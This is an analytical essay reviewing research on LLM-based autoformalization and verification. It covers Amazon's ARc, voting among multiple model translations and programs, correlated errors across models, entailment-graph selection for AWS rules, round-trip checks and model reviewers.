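*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes ARc. (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues posted a first version under the same title in 2025.) A language model first turns the policy document into a policy model, which is a list of variables with English descriptions and a set of rules that an SMT solver can read. For each question and answer, language models then write premises P and conclusions C using those variables.

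In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks about visiting a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this isn't enough. A visit costs $35.75 with the normal senior discount, so the chatbot seems right. But under its admission policy, the park also sells credits below face value, and the solver found that a visitor who uses them can get in for about $35.34. ARc therefore didn't approve the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both called it valid when asked directly.

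The solver's verdict is only as good as the translation it receives, so ARc translates each answer redundantly:

1. It sends the question and answer to k language models and gets k translations. The experiments used three.
2. For each pair of P and C in any translation, it counts the translations that support the claim P → C, and divides by k to get a confidence score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, which is 3/3 by default, ARc abstains. It reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows two translations with a case that separates them.
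4. Otherwise the solver checks the claim against the policy model. ARc approves the answer as valid only if the rules and P together entail C.

The score for a claim is

confidence = (number of translations T with T ⊨ (P → C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k,

where ⊨ means "entails". The second condition matters because an implication with an impossible premise is true automatically. Without it, a translation that ruled out P would support every conclusion about P.

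This is the unanimity rule with a weaker test than logical equivalence, since T only has to entail the claim. In the alarm example, the translation G(a → (c U r)) would support G(a → (c W r)), but not the other way round. If two models wrote U and one wrote W, the entailment test would score 3/3 and the equivalence test 2/3. Accepting only what all the translations entail is cautious, but the accepted claim may be weaker than what the chatbot said.

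### What unanimity removed

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. Of these answers, 377 followed from the document and 186 did not. They ran ARc three times on each answer, which gave 1,131 decisions where approving the answer was correct and 558 where it was incorrect.

| Rule | Correct approvals | False approvals | False, as % of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
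| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Threshold 2/3 | 191 | 14 | 6.8 |
| Threshold 3/3 | 169 | 10 | 5.6 |

Requiring full agreement removed 17 of the 27 false approvals (63%) and 148 of the 317 correct ones (47%). Discarding the same number of approvals at random would have left about 14 false ones on average, and ten or fewer roughly 8% of the time. So agreement probably favours correct translations, but this experiment can't establish that.

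The headline figures look better because An and colleagues measure soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals. Soundness rose from 98.4% to 99.4%. They chose this measure because their customers want to know how often requests lead to wrong approvals. They acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness just by approving less, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that ARc approved, which fell from 28.0% to 14.9%.

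One translation led to a false approval in 27 of 558 decisions, or 4.8%. If the three translations failed independently, all three would lead to a false approval in 0.048³ of the decisions, an expected 0.06 false approvals in total, but ARc had ten.

The 2/3 rule approved 205 answers, while a single translation approved 344. This is odd because a plain majority vote would probably approve about as many answers as a single translation. The reason may be that a translation that differs from the others adds its own claim, which scores 1/3 and makes ARc report an ambiguity. In that case, the 2/3 setting is almost as strict as unanimity, and the table doesn't include a true majority vote.

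An and colleagues also asked a language model to judge each answer directly, without formal logic. One call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 400 correct and 35 false approvals. Requiring three judges to agree reduced these to 366 and 30, a much smaller drop than for translations. The translations differed from one another more often than the judges' verdicts did. Some of the differences between translations must have been harmless, since requiring translations to agree removed almost half of the correct approvals.

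### Why ten false approvals survived

The ten remaining false approvals could come from errors in the policy model as well as from shared translation errors. The solver compares all three translations with the same policy model, which a language model wrote without human review in this experiment. If the policy model contains a wrong rule, ARc can approve a false answer even when all three translations are correct. If wrong rules caused all ten false approvals and the vote caught every translation error, the totals would be compatible with translators that fail independently.

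The shared list of variables can also create shared errors. If the policy model has no variable for "the passenger did not travel", no translator can express that condition, however different the translators are. But the solver can compare the translations only if they share a list.

The sample is smaller than it looks because the runs were repeated. Each answer could be approved up to three times, so ten false approvals could come from only four answers. The calculation of 0.06 also assumes that all 558 decisions were equally hard, but Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that varying difficulty alone can produce many joint failures.

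Finally, some of the labels may be wrong. An and colleagues made their false answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition from a correct answer. If the question already states that the condition holds, the shortened answer is still correct but is labeled false. ARc would then be right to approve it, and all three translations would agree. If ARc approved four such answers every time, they would more than account for the ten.

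Label errors are common in related benchmarks. *ReForm* (2025) reports semantic errors in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a high rate of ambiguous and incorrect formalizations in one part of FOLIO, an expert-written first-order logic dataset. Such errors can make models look more alike than they are, because models that give the same right answer are all marked wrong when the label is wrong.

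It is also unclear how much ARc's translators differed from one another. An and colleagues write that ARc compares translations "across diverse models", and their algorithm loops over a set of models. But they never name the models, and an appendix describes the setup as three calls. They also don't compare the results with three samples from a single model. The experiment therefore shows how well agreement among three translations worked, but it can't show how much of that was due to using different models.

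### Reviewing the policy, and voting on verdicts

A small case study suggests that the shared policy model matters. An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy twice, once automatically and once with several hours of human revision, and tested both versions on 62 statements and answers, 44 of them correct and 18 incorrect.

| Policy model | Correct approvals | False approvals | Recall (%) |
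| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | 11 | 2 | 25.0 |
| Revised by people | 20 | 0 | 45.5 |

Recall nearly doubled, whereas adding translations in the larger experiment cut recall almost in half. False approvals fell from two to none, but with only 18 incorrect answers, a false-approval rate as high as 15% would still produce none about 5% of the time. The reviewers had also used about two thirds of the tests while revising the policy, so the improvement may partly come from fitting the policy to those tests.

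The revisions dealt with problems that a vote on the answers can't solve. The policy says near the start that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions later. The automatic version turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. Another rule gave a refund to anyone denied boarding, so the two rules contradicted each other for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated. Three identical translations of that passenger's question would all run into the same contradiction. The policy also offers a refund for delays of at least five hours, but only the airline can settle whether that includes passengers who still took the flight.

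LINC, a 2023 system by Olausson and colleagues, samples several translations from one model, runs a theorem prover on each, and takes the majority verdict. Since LINC never compares the formulas, the samples can use different names for the same thing. However, the only verdicts are valid, invalid and unknown, so two translations with different meanings can count as agreeing. If one sample drops a condition and another misreads a different one, both may still come out as valid.

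On the 1,689 ARc decisions, LINC made 75 correct approvals and one false one, a lower error rate among approvals than ARc's. One possible reason is that LINC formalizes the policy again for each question, so a bad rule doesn't affect every question about that document. But LINC couldn't produce a verdict for 696 of the decisions, and its recall was only 6.6%, so the answers it approved may just have been the easiest ones.

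### Forty-eight programs for one specification

Studies of generated programs can isolate the effect of using different models more clearly, because programs are easy to run and compare. The classic example is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs without talking to each other. Each program takes radar readings, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake.

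Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated this with the original specification. They used five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 on a million inputs, counting a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from the reference program's output.

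Most of the programs were very reliable. Twenty-seven never failed, and only one failed on more than 1,000 inputs, with 10,469 failures. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. About 85 of the expected 115 are chance overlaps with the worst program, so the gap is larger than it looks. Among the 17 Rust programs, at least two failed on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 5.

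Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

These averages are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18 programs, and 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 is 131.0, almost exactly the published average for groups of three. Voting therefore removed nearly all of the scattered failures but a much smaller share of the shared ones. The worst program alone contributes 218 to the single-program average of 387, but any two correct programs outvote it. On the 419 shared inputs, a single program fails with probability 37.5% (18/48), and a group of three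 fails with probability 31%.

Larger groups do better because fewer than half of the programs have this fault. A vote of five programs would fail on those inputs about 27% of the time, and a vote of all 48 would get them right, 30 to 18. The unanimity rule looks worse on these inputs. All three programs agree in 28% of groups of three, and about one in six of those groups agrees on the wrong output.

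The shared mistake was in a condition on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points lie nearly on a line, even though a much smaller circle contains them. Ron and colleagues found this mistake across languages and agents. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent, so changing the agent helped only a little.

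Some failures came from the specification itself. For two conditions about angles, a programmer can compare either the angle or its complement with a threshold. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but differ slightly under the specification's rule for comparing numbers. The reference program used one and some Gemini programs used the other, so the tests counted those programs as wrong. This resembles the case where an engineer means W but the reference uses U.

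Choosing the right model would have worked better than voting, since none of the Codex programs that passed the screening failed on any of the million inputs. But an engineer couldn't have known this in advance, and the experiment covers only one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language.

### More models, more problems

Nogueira and colleagues, whose definition of failure independence appeared earlier, tested this on a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt, five times each. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests. Of the rest, 68% were completely correct.

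To measure how much voting helps, Nogueira and colleagues calculate a ratio that they call redundancy effectiveness. It compares the actual gain from a majority vote with the gain that independent failures would have produced:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

Reliability is the share of problems solved completely. An average solution scored 0.88, a vote of three scored 0.90, and a vote of five scored 0.91. These scores are averages over problems, so the 0.88 isn't comparable with the 68%. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three solutions and 0.44 with five, so voting achieved less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. The table shows how effectiveness depended on where the solutions came from.

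| Solutions in the vote | Three, same | Three, different | Five, same | Five, different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the largest difference. With three solutions, all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with further samples of themselves. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which is bad news for anyone hoping to get independent formalizations by rewording the instructions. (One of the prompts even asked the model for an unconventional solution.)

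Results also depended on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, with an effectiveness of 0.59 for three solutions and 0.69 for five. Voting among weak models helped little, and for one pair a vote of five solutions did worse than a single solution. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems for which its solutions survived to testing. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97%.

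Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems. On one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. If this is typical, counting programs that fail the same tests underestimates how often models misunderstand a problem in the same way.

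Nogueira and colleagues tested fairly small or old models, not the strongest systems available in 2026. They point out that their problems are a best case for independence, because each is precisely stated and has a single correct behaviour.

### Matching wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to see whether two models have made the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used public leaderboard answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions in HELM, and from 349 models to about 12,000 questions in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

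On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The pair that agreed most, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

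Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which model traits are associated with matching errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. So picking models from different companies reduces matching errors somewhat, but picking the best model from each company may lose part of that benefit.

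This may not conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that stronger models had less correlated failures, because each study measures a different one of Tieman and Markou's two factors. Nogueira and colleagues measure whether two models fail on the same tests more often than their failure counts would predict, and Kim and colleagues measure whether two models give the same wrong answer once both have failed. Two strong models could rarely fail together and still make the same mistake when they do.

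Some of the accuracy effect may also come from the questions. When two accurate models both miss a question, the question probably has a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. A baseline of one in three doesn't account for either possibility.

The correction for chance agreement that Tieman and Markou make, described earlier, does account for tempting options. Even so, the 38 models they tested on ten benchmarks shared more errors than chance would explain. They treat accuracy as something to control for and look for a different predictor, which is how similar the models' writing is. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared two models' texts x and y by compression:

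distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the length of a text after compression and xy is the two texts joined together. If the texts have many patterns in common, the compressor can store the pair in little more space than one of them alone, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou also subtract the part of the distance that remains after scrambling the texts, since this part reflects only how often each character occurs.

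Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The association was moderate, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou score shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible. The average score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the most different. Choosing models that write differently could therefore cut shared errors in excess of chance by about half. Similarity of meaning was almost useless for choosing a pair, since the score was about 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs.

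Shared errors also affect checks when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. In the SCP-NL2TL experiments, OpenAI models did both the translation and the back-translation check. If these models misread a sentence in the same way, back-translation is less likely to expose the error.

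### From programs and quizzes to formalizations

Writing a program from a specification is the closer of the two tasks to formalization. In both, a model translates English into a formal language and can leave out a condition or choose one of two readings. But programs also fail for reasons that a formalization avoids. A logician can state that some point lies within distance r of all three given points without working out how to find it, so the circle mistake would probably be rarer in formalizations. The ambiguity in the angle problem's specification would affect formalizations in the same way.

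Voting on program outputs can also correct errors that voting on whole formulas cannot. If three programs are each wrong on different inputs, their majority output is still always right, because the other two outvote whichever one fails. A vote among formulas selects one of the candidates, and a formula that is wrong on even one trace is incorrect, so the vote cannot succeed if all three contain an error.

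Multiple-choice questions resemble formalization less than programming problems do. Each question has only two to nine wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly will often match by chance. A requirement has unlimited wrong formalizations, which should make chance matches rarer. However, only a few of these are natural misreadings, such as U for W or a missing G, and models may make the same misreading as often as they choose the same tempting quiz option. It is unclear which effect is stronger. Ambiguity probably makes shared errors more common for requirements than for programs or quizzes, because contest problems and quiz questions are designed to have one intended answer.

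Suppose two models each formalize 20% of requirements wrongly, both are wrong on 10%, and their wrong formulas are equivalent in 60% of those cases. The models then agree on 76% of requirements, and 7.9% of the formulas they agree on are wrong. If their errors were independent, with the same 60% match rate, 3.6% of those formulas would be wrong. Agreement would still be useful, since a single model is wrong 20% of the time, but an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of error by about half.

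Some results on formalization suggest that different models make different mistakes. In ConformalNL2LTL, adding DeepSeek v3 removed most of the questions that GPT-4o's uncertainty had caused, so the two models must usually have given weight to different wrong symbols. But this isn't evidence about GPT-4o's confident mistakes. Brunello and colleagues report that models from different families have "complementary error patterns" in first-order logic and see this as a reason to combine them, but they don't give a joint failure rate in that passage. However, most of the models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested failed on the same requirement, which concerned a manual override.

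To estimate the numbers in the illustration, a researcher would need at least two models to formalize the same requirements with the same propositions, and a human to judge each formalization. Much of this material already exists. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) ran one formalization pipeline with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and their solver, Z3, answered every equivalence query in under a second. With outputs like these, a researcher could count the requirements that both models got wrong and check how often their wrong formulas are equivalent.

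## When is the most common formalization wrong, and what can reveal it?

The most common formalization is wrong whenever the model's usual reading of a requirement differs from the author's. This can happen when the requirement has two reasonable readings and the model usually produces the one the author didn't intend. More samples don't fix this, so researchers have tried asking a model about the differences between candidates, translating a formula into English and back, and having a model review the formula against the requirement.

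### A rule about logging

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses rules for Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engineers describe a planned AWS system in a template, which a program can check before anything runs. One rule concerns API Gateway, a service that receives requests and passes them to other programs. The rule begins "All methods in Amazon API Gateway stage has logging enabled". A stage is one deployed version of an interface, and its methods are the operations that callers can request.

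Let M stand for "the stage has at least one configured method" and L for "every configured method has logging enabled". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten formulas for this rule, and the SMT solver cvc5 sorted them into four classes. Each class in the table is strictly stronger than the one after it.

| Formula | Candidates | A stage with no methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M ∧ L | 3 | breaks the rule |
| M → L | 4 | passes |
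| weaker than M → L | 1 | passes |
| weaker still | 2 | passes |

L is true of a stage with no methods, because no method there lacks logging. M → L is therefore equivalent to L, and a vote would choose this shared meaning. But AWS treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation, so the intended formula is M ∧ L.

The textbook translation of "all methods have logging" is L, so the majority reading isn't careless. Preferring M ∧ L requires knowing how AWS treats an empty stage, which the sentence doesn't mention.

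The margin was only 4 to 3, but seven of the ten candidates wrongly allow an empty stage, since the two weakest classes also allow it. The entailment test in Amazon's ARc would not have helped either, because seven candidates entail L and only three entail M ∧ L.

### Semantic entropy

Acar and Goldweber also report how much the ten candidates disagreed, using a measure that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023 to detect answers that a model has made up. Semantic entropy is the spread of a model's answers over classes of answers with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of candidates in class i, it is

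H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Ten candidates in one class give 0 bits, and ten in ten different classes give about 3.32. The logging rule gives 1.85.

Entropy does not measure whether the most common formalization is right. Suppose nine of ten candidates for the alarm requirement use U and one uses W. The entropy is only 0.47 bits, but the most common formalization is wrong if the engineer meant W. Now suppose five candidates are correct and the other five each contain a different mistake. The entropy is 2.16 bits, higher than for the logging rule, even though the most common formalization is correct.

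A shared error lowers the entropy because it puts many candidates in one class. When every sample contains the same error, the entropy is zero, just as it is when every sample is right. The unanimous but wrong translations in the SCP-NL2TL experiments would all have had an entropy of zero.

### Sixty-four rules

Acar and Goldweber tested 64 established rules covering 20 kinds of AWS resource. For 44 rules, all candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert judged the formula that a majority vote would choose. It matched the expert's formula on 8 rules and was too strict on 7, so it might reject permitted configurations. On the remaining 5 it was unsafe because it accepted a configuration that the rule forbids.

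An error shared by every candidate could occur only in the study's 44 unanimous rules, and the researchers report no accuracy for those. They deployed conforming and violating templates for each rule, so they could probably have tested the unanimous formulas on those templates too. If all 44 formulas were right, the vote matched the expert on 52 of 64 rules (81%) and was unsafe on 5 (8%). Any shared errors would make those figures worse.

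### Ordering the candidates by strength

Acar and Goldweber instead use the order of strength among the candidates, which a vote ignores. They observe that a formula can be useful without matching the requirement exactly. If a program will enforce the formula, the formula should be sufficient, meaning that every configuration it accepts satisfies the requirement. If an engineer will rely on the formula as a fact about somebody else's system, it should be necessary, meaning that it holds whenever the requirement does.

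The method works as follows:

1. A solver groups the candidates into equivalence classes and draws an arrow from each class to every strictly weaker one. The result is an entailment graph.
2. The program starts from the strongest class. For an arrow from u to a weaker formula v, it computes v ∧ ¬u, which describes the situations that v accepts and u rejects.
3. It gives a language model the requirement and its background in English and asks whether all of those extra situations satisfy the requirement. It moves to v if the answer is yes and stays at u otherwise.
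4. When it can't move any further, it has the weakest sufficient candidates.
5. A second search climbs from the weakest class. For the same arrow it asks whether the requirement guarantees v → u, which is what v lacks compared with u. This search ends at the strongest necessary candidates.

If u is sufficient, then v is sufficient exactly when v ∧ ¬u is, so it is enough to ask about this difference. This is because any situation that v accepts either satisfies u, and therefore the requirement, or satisfies v ∧ ¬u.

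For the logging rule, M ∧ L and M → L differ only when ¬M holds, meaning that a stage has no methods. The background doesn't establish that such a stage complies, so the downward search stays at M ∧ L. The upward search reaches M → L and stops there, because the rule doesn't guarantee that any method exists. Since the two results differ only on stages with no methods, the question for the engineer is whether such a stage should pass. An entropy of 1.85 bits shows that the candidates disagree but doesn't identify this question.

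The right formalization of a sentence can also change with the background. Acar and Goldweber illustrate this with "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" and some candidate formulas they wrote themselves. If the service handles card payments under the industry's security standard, both searches end at the formula that requires certificates on both sides of the connection and a signed token for payments. On a trusted internal network, any valid credential is sufficient, and the requirement guarantees only that any requests the service receives carry credentials. A newly installed service with no credential checks and no traffic falls in between, much like the stage with no methods.

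The same procedure would work for the alarm requirement, since the three formulas form a chain. The program would start at G(a → (c U r)) and query the model on traces where an alarm sounds, the door stays closed forever and no reset comes. If the model accepts those traces, the search moves to G(a → (c W r)). The model should then reject the traces where the door opens during a later alarm, and the search ends at the W formula.

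If the model is unsure, the program stays at U, which is sufficient under either reading. The method therefore gives the stricter result when the background leaves a question open, which is part of why it succeeds on the logging rule, where AWS wanted the strict reading. If AWS had wanted the lenient one, the vote would have been right and the graph would have been too strict. Strictness is reasonable when a program only rejects bad configurations. It is more harmful when a synthesis tool builds a controller from the formula, because U makes the controller issue a reset after every alarm.

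### What the graph gained

Acar and Goldweber compared four ways of choosing a candidate on the 20 rules with more than one class. Universal Self-Consistency, a method from 2023, shows a model all the candidates and asks it for the most consistent one. The last row is an ablation, in which they removed the graph to see what it contributed. They asked the same model about each candidate separately and chose the weakest one it judged sufficient.

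| Method | Matches expert | Too strict | Too weak | Rejects every candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A gap as large as 18 matches to 8 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, even if the two methods' matches overlapped as little as these totals allow. The evidence on unsafe choices is weaker, because a method that is unsafe on 14% of such rules would still make no unsafe choice on 20 of them about 5% of the time.

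With a perfect model, the last two rows would match, so the gap between them comes from the model's mistakes. Without the graph, the model gave contradictory answers on three rules, passing a formula while failing a stronger one that implies it. Acar and Goldweber conclude that a model answers small questions about a difference more reliably than large questions about a whole formula.

But part of the gap has a simpler cause. Their program assumes the strongest candidates are sufficient and never asks the model about them. It therefore can't reject every candidate, and it starts from the strict end, where unsafe choices are rarer. In a larger study, the researchers found that always taking the strongest candidate would have been at least as strict as the graph's choice on 83–91% of the rules.

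This assumption matters most for the 44 unanimous rules. A graph with one class has no arrows, so the program returns that class without querying the model. The weakest sufficient and strongest necessary candidates are then the same formula, and the method counts the rule as unambiguous even if all the formalizations share an error.

In the theory, the search starts from the formula "false", so it first checks whether the strongest candidate is sufficient. Doing this check in practice would risk rejecting good candidates. The version without the graph applied it to every candidate and, for six rules, rejected them all, although the candidates for each of those rules included the expert's formula.

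Asking how two formulas differ is a poor way to find a requirement that both omit, as one published exchange illustrates. The rule requires that an instance with a certain IPv6 setting be "Nitro-based" (Nitro is Amazon's newer server hardware) and run in a subnet that supports IPv6. According to the English summary in the log, the stronger of two candidates only requires that the template name some instance type and a subnet that supports IPv6. The model rejected the weaker candidate because that one didn't require naming an instance type. Neither formula, as summarized, requires the type to be Nitro-based, though the summary is abridged and the full formulas may contain more.

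### Three unsafe choices

For the larger study, Acar and Goldweber added two slightly altered versions of each rule, bringing the total to 192. This time a single prompt asked for ten distinct formulas, and the model had no background on the rules. Candidates for 152 rules fell into more than one class. The study is weak evidence about majority voting because the prompt discouraged the repetition that a vote counts, and 33 rules had no single largest class.

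It is more useful as evidence about the graph. The same model, used as an auditor, flagged 13 of the graph's 152 choices. The researchers inspected them by hand and found all 13 too weak. For 10 of these rules, every candidate was too weak, and the program returned one anyway because it never checks whether the strongest candidates are strong enough. The researchers count those 10 as abstentions, which makes the graph safe on 149 rules (98.0%). If we count the formulas the program returned, it was safe on 139 (91.4%).

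In the other three cases the model accepted a difference that it should have refused:

- Two were versions of the same rule, which requires a setting called TransitEncryption to be "ENABLED". The chosen formula also accepted "enabled", since the model reasoned that the rule didn't specify capital letters. AWS recognizes only the capitalized value, so a template with the lowercase one doesn't turn encryption on.
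- The third rule requires a certain name for code included directly in the template, followed by "(Node.js and Python only)". The model took the parenthesis to mean that the rule doesn't apply to other languages. The chosen formula therefore let a Java template pass, although AWS can't deploy one with code included in this way.

Acar and Goldweber call the reading in the third case "textually defensible". They expect that giving the model the list of permitted values would have prevented all three errors, but they haven't tested this.

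There may be more than three. The researchers inspected only the choices that the auditor flagged, and they consider the auditor too lenient. On the 20 rules, it accepted 75% of the majority vote's choices, while the expert accepted 44%. (Exactly 75% of those choices were safe, so the auditor may simply have accepted any formula that was strict enough.)

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions about differences and audited the results. Acar and Goldweber warn that the model can misread the rule the same way in all three roles. They found that 86% of the questions about differences got the same answer all five times, but because of this risk they describe that result as weak evidence of correctness.

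A better test used the expert's formulas for the 20 rules as the rules' true meaning. Of 30 differences that the model had accepted, the solver confirmed 22, found one wrong and couldn't decide the other seven, because they depended on facts nobody had formalized. In the wrong one, the model looked at cloud functions one at a time and missed a second function that broke the rule.

An entailment graph can select a correct reading that only a minority of the candidates have, if the model identifies it as correct when asked about the difference. It repeats any error that every candidate contains, and can repeat an error that the model makes both when translating and when answering.

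### Translating there and back

A graph is useful only when the candidates differ, but the round-trip check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (ICML 2026) can test a single formula. A model formalizes the requirement, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English without seeing the original. The solver then checks whether the first and last formulas are equivalent. Li and colleagues also used back-translation, but they scored the similarity of the two English texts instead of comparing formulas.

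The researchers tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each call included a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates. On the first attempt, between 45% and 66% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the code. When a rule failed, a model compared the original rule, the back-translation and both formulas, identified the first faulty step, and had that step redone, up to three times. After these repairs, 78–86% of the rules passed.

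To find out whether passing means anything, the researchers compared each original rule with its back-translation. They used an older, smaller language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a rule as "drifted" if the model labelled the two texts contradictory or unrelated. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rules and model | Drifted among passing rules | Drifted among failing rules | Ratio |
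| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic, Claude | 12 of 128 (9.4%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 1.4 |
| Traffic, GPT | 17 of 124 (13.7%) | 9 of 26 (34.6%) | 2.5 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 1.9 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 1.9 |

In all four rows of the table, rules that failed the check drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed it, though the failing groups are small. Far more rules passed than failed, so passing rules still accounted for 57 of the 80 cases of drift.

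The ratio also depends on how the researchers defined drift. They labeled a back-translation "weakened" if it asked for less than the original and "strengthened" if it asked for more. Weakened texts were about as common among passing rules as among failing ones, and strengthened texts were more common among passing rules. The researchers counted only contradictory and unrelated texts as drift because those labels separated the two groups cleanly. Choosing labels for that reason makes a ratio above 1 likely from the start. It also leaves out the labels a dropped condition would most naturally get, and omissions were the largest group of errors in Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment.

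The design can't reliably catch a dropped condition. If the first formula leaves it out, an accurate back-translation and the second formula will leave it out too, so the rule passes. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. If the second and third steps never made a mistake, the two formulas would always match, however unfaithful the first one was. For the alarm requirement, a model that writes U would get back something like "the door stays closed until a reset, which must eventually come", and would write U again with more confidence.

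The check probably works because a difficult rule, such as a sentence with nested exceptions, tends to go wrong in the first translation and again in the third, often in a different way. The researchers examined 26 rules that no repair method could fix and found exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depend on other quantities, and concepts missing from the vocabulary. The check can reveal errors where the model is inconsistent, but if the model's own formula clearly expresses a misreading, the later translations repeat it and the check misses it.

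In the repair step, by contrast, the model that names the faulty step sees the original rule. Claude named the first formalization in only 25–32% of its diagnoses and the second in more than half. GPT-5.2 named the first formalization 83% of the time on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Its prompt included an instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error. When the researchers removed that instruction and reran the diagnosis on the same failures, the traffic figure fell from 85% to 9%.

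### Having a model review the formula

That swing of 76 points is a warning about model reviewers in general, because the failures themselves hadn't changed. But a reviewer has something that a vote and a round trip both lack, namely the original sentence, and strong models are good at whole verdicts. On FaithAlign, the collection of annotated English and Lean statements that Feng and colleagues built, GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on whether a statement was faithful had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful statements and the accuracy on unfaithful ones.)

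Suppose three samples vote unanimously for a wrong formula 13% of the time, as in the earlier worked example. If a reviewer judged both correct and incorrect formulas with 93.1% accuracy, whatever mistake the translator made, about 1% of the formulas it accepted would be wrong. If it shared half of the translator's misreadings, about 8% would be wrong. The gain from a reviewer therefore depends mostly on whether it reads the requirement differently from the translator.

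Astra is much weaker at locating errors, with an F1 score of 47.8%. On statements with two or more defects, it found all of them only 4.5% of the time. When a statement had exactly two, it found just one in 68% of cases, compared with the 48% expected if it had found each defect independently. Somebody who fixes the one reported defect may then believe that the formula is correct.

Asking the same model to review a statement again adds little, because reviewers, like translators, tend to fail on the same difficult items. On average, a model failed to find 64% of the defects in any of its three attempts. Astra found every defect in 34.3% of the defective statements on a single attempt. If its attempts succeeded independently, at least one of three would find every defect in about 72% of the statements, but the highest rate that any of the eight models reached over three attempts was 40.2%.

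Using a different model may help more, though the evidence is indirect. In the round-trip experiments, the number of traffic rules that passed rose from 124 to 136, and the number of wildlife rules from 60 to 72, when Claude replaced GPT-5.2 only for identifying the faulty step. These increases show that more formulas were consistent, but not necessarily that more were faithful.

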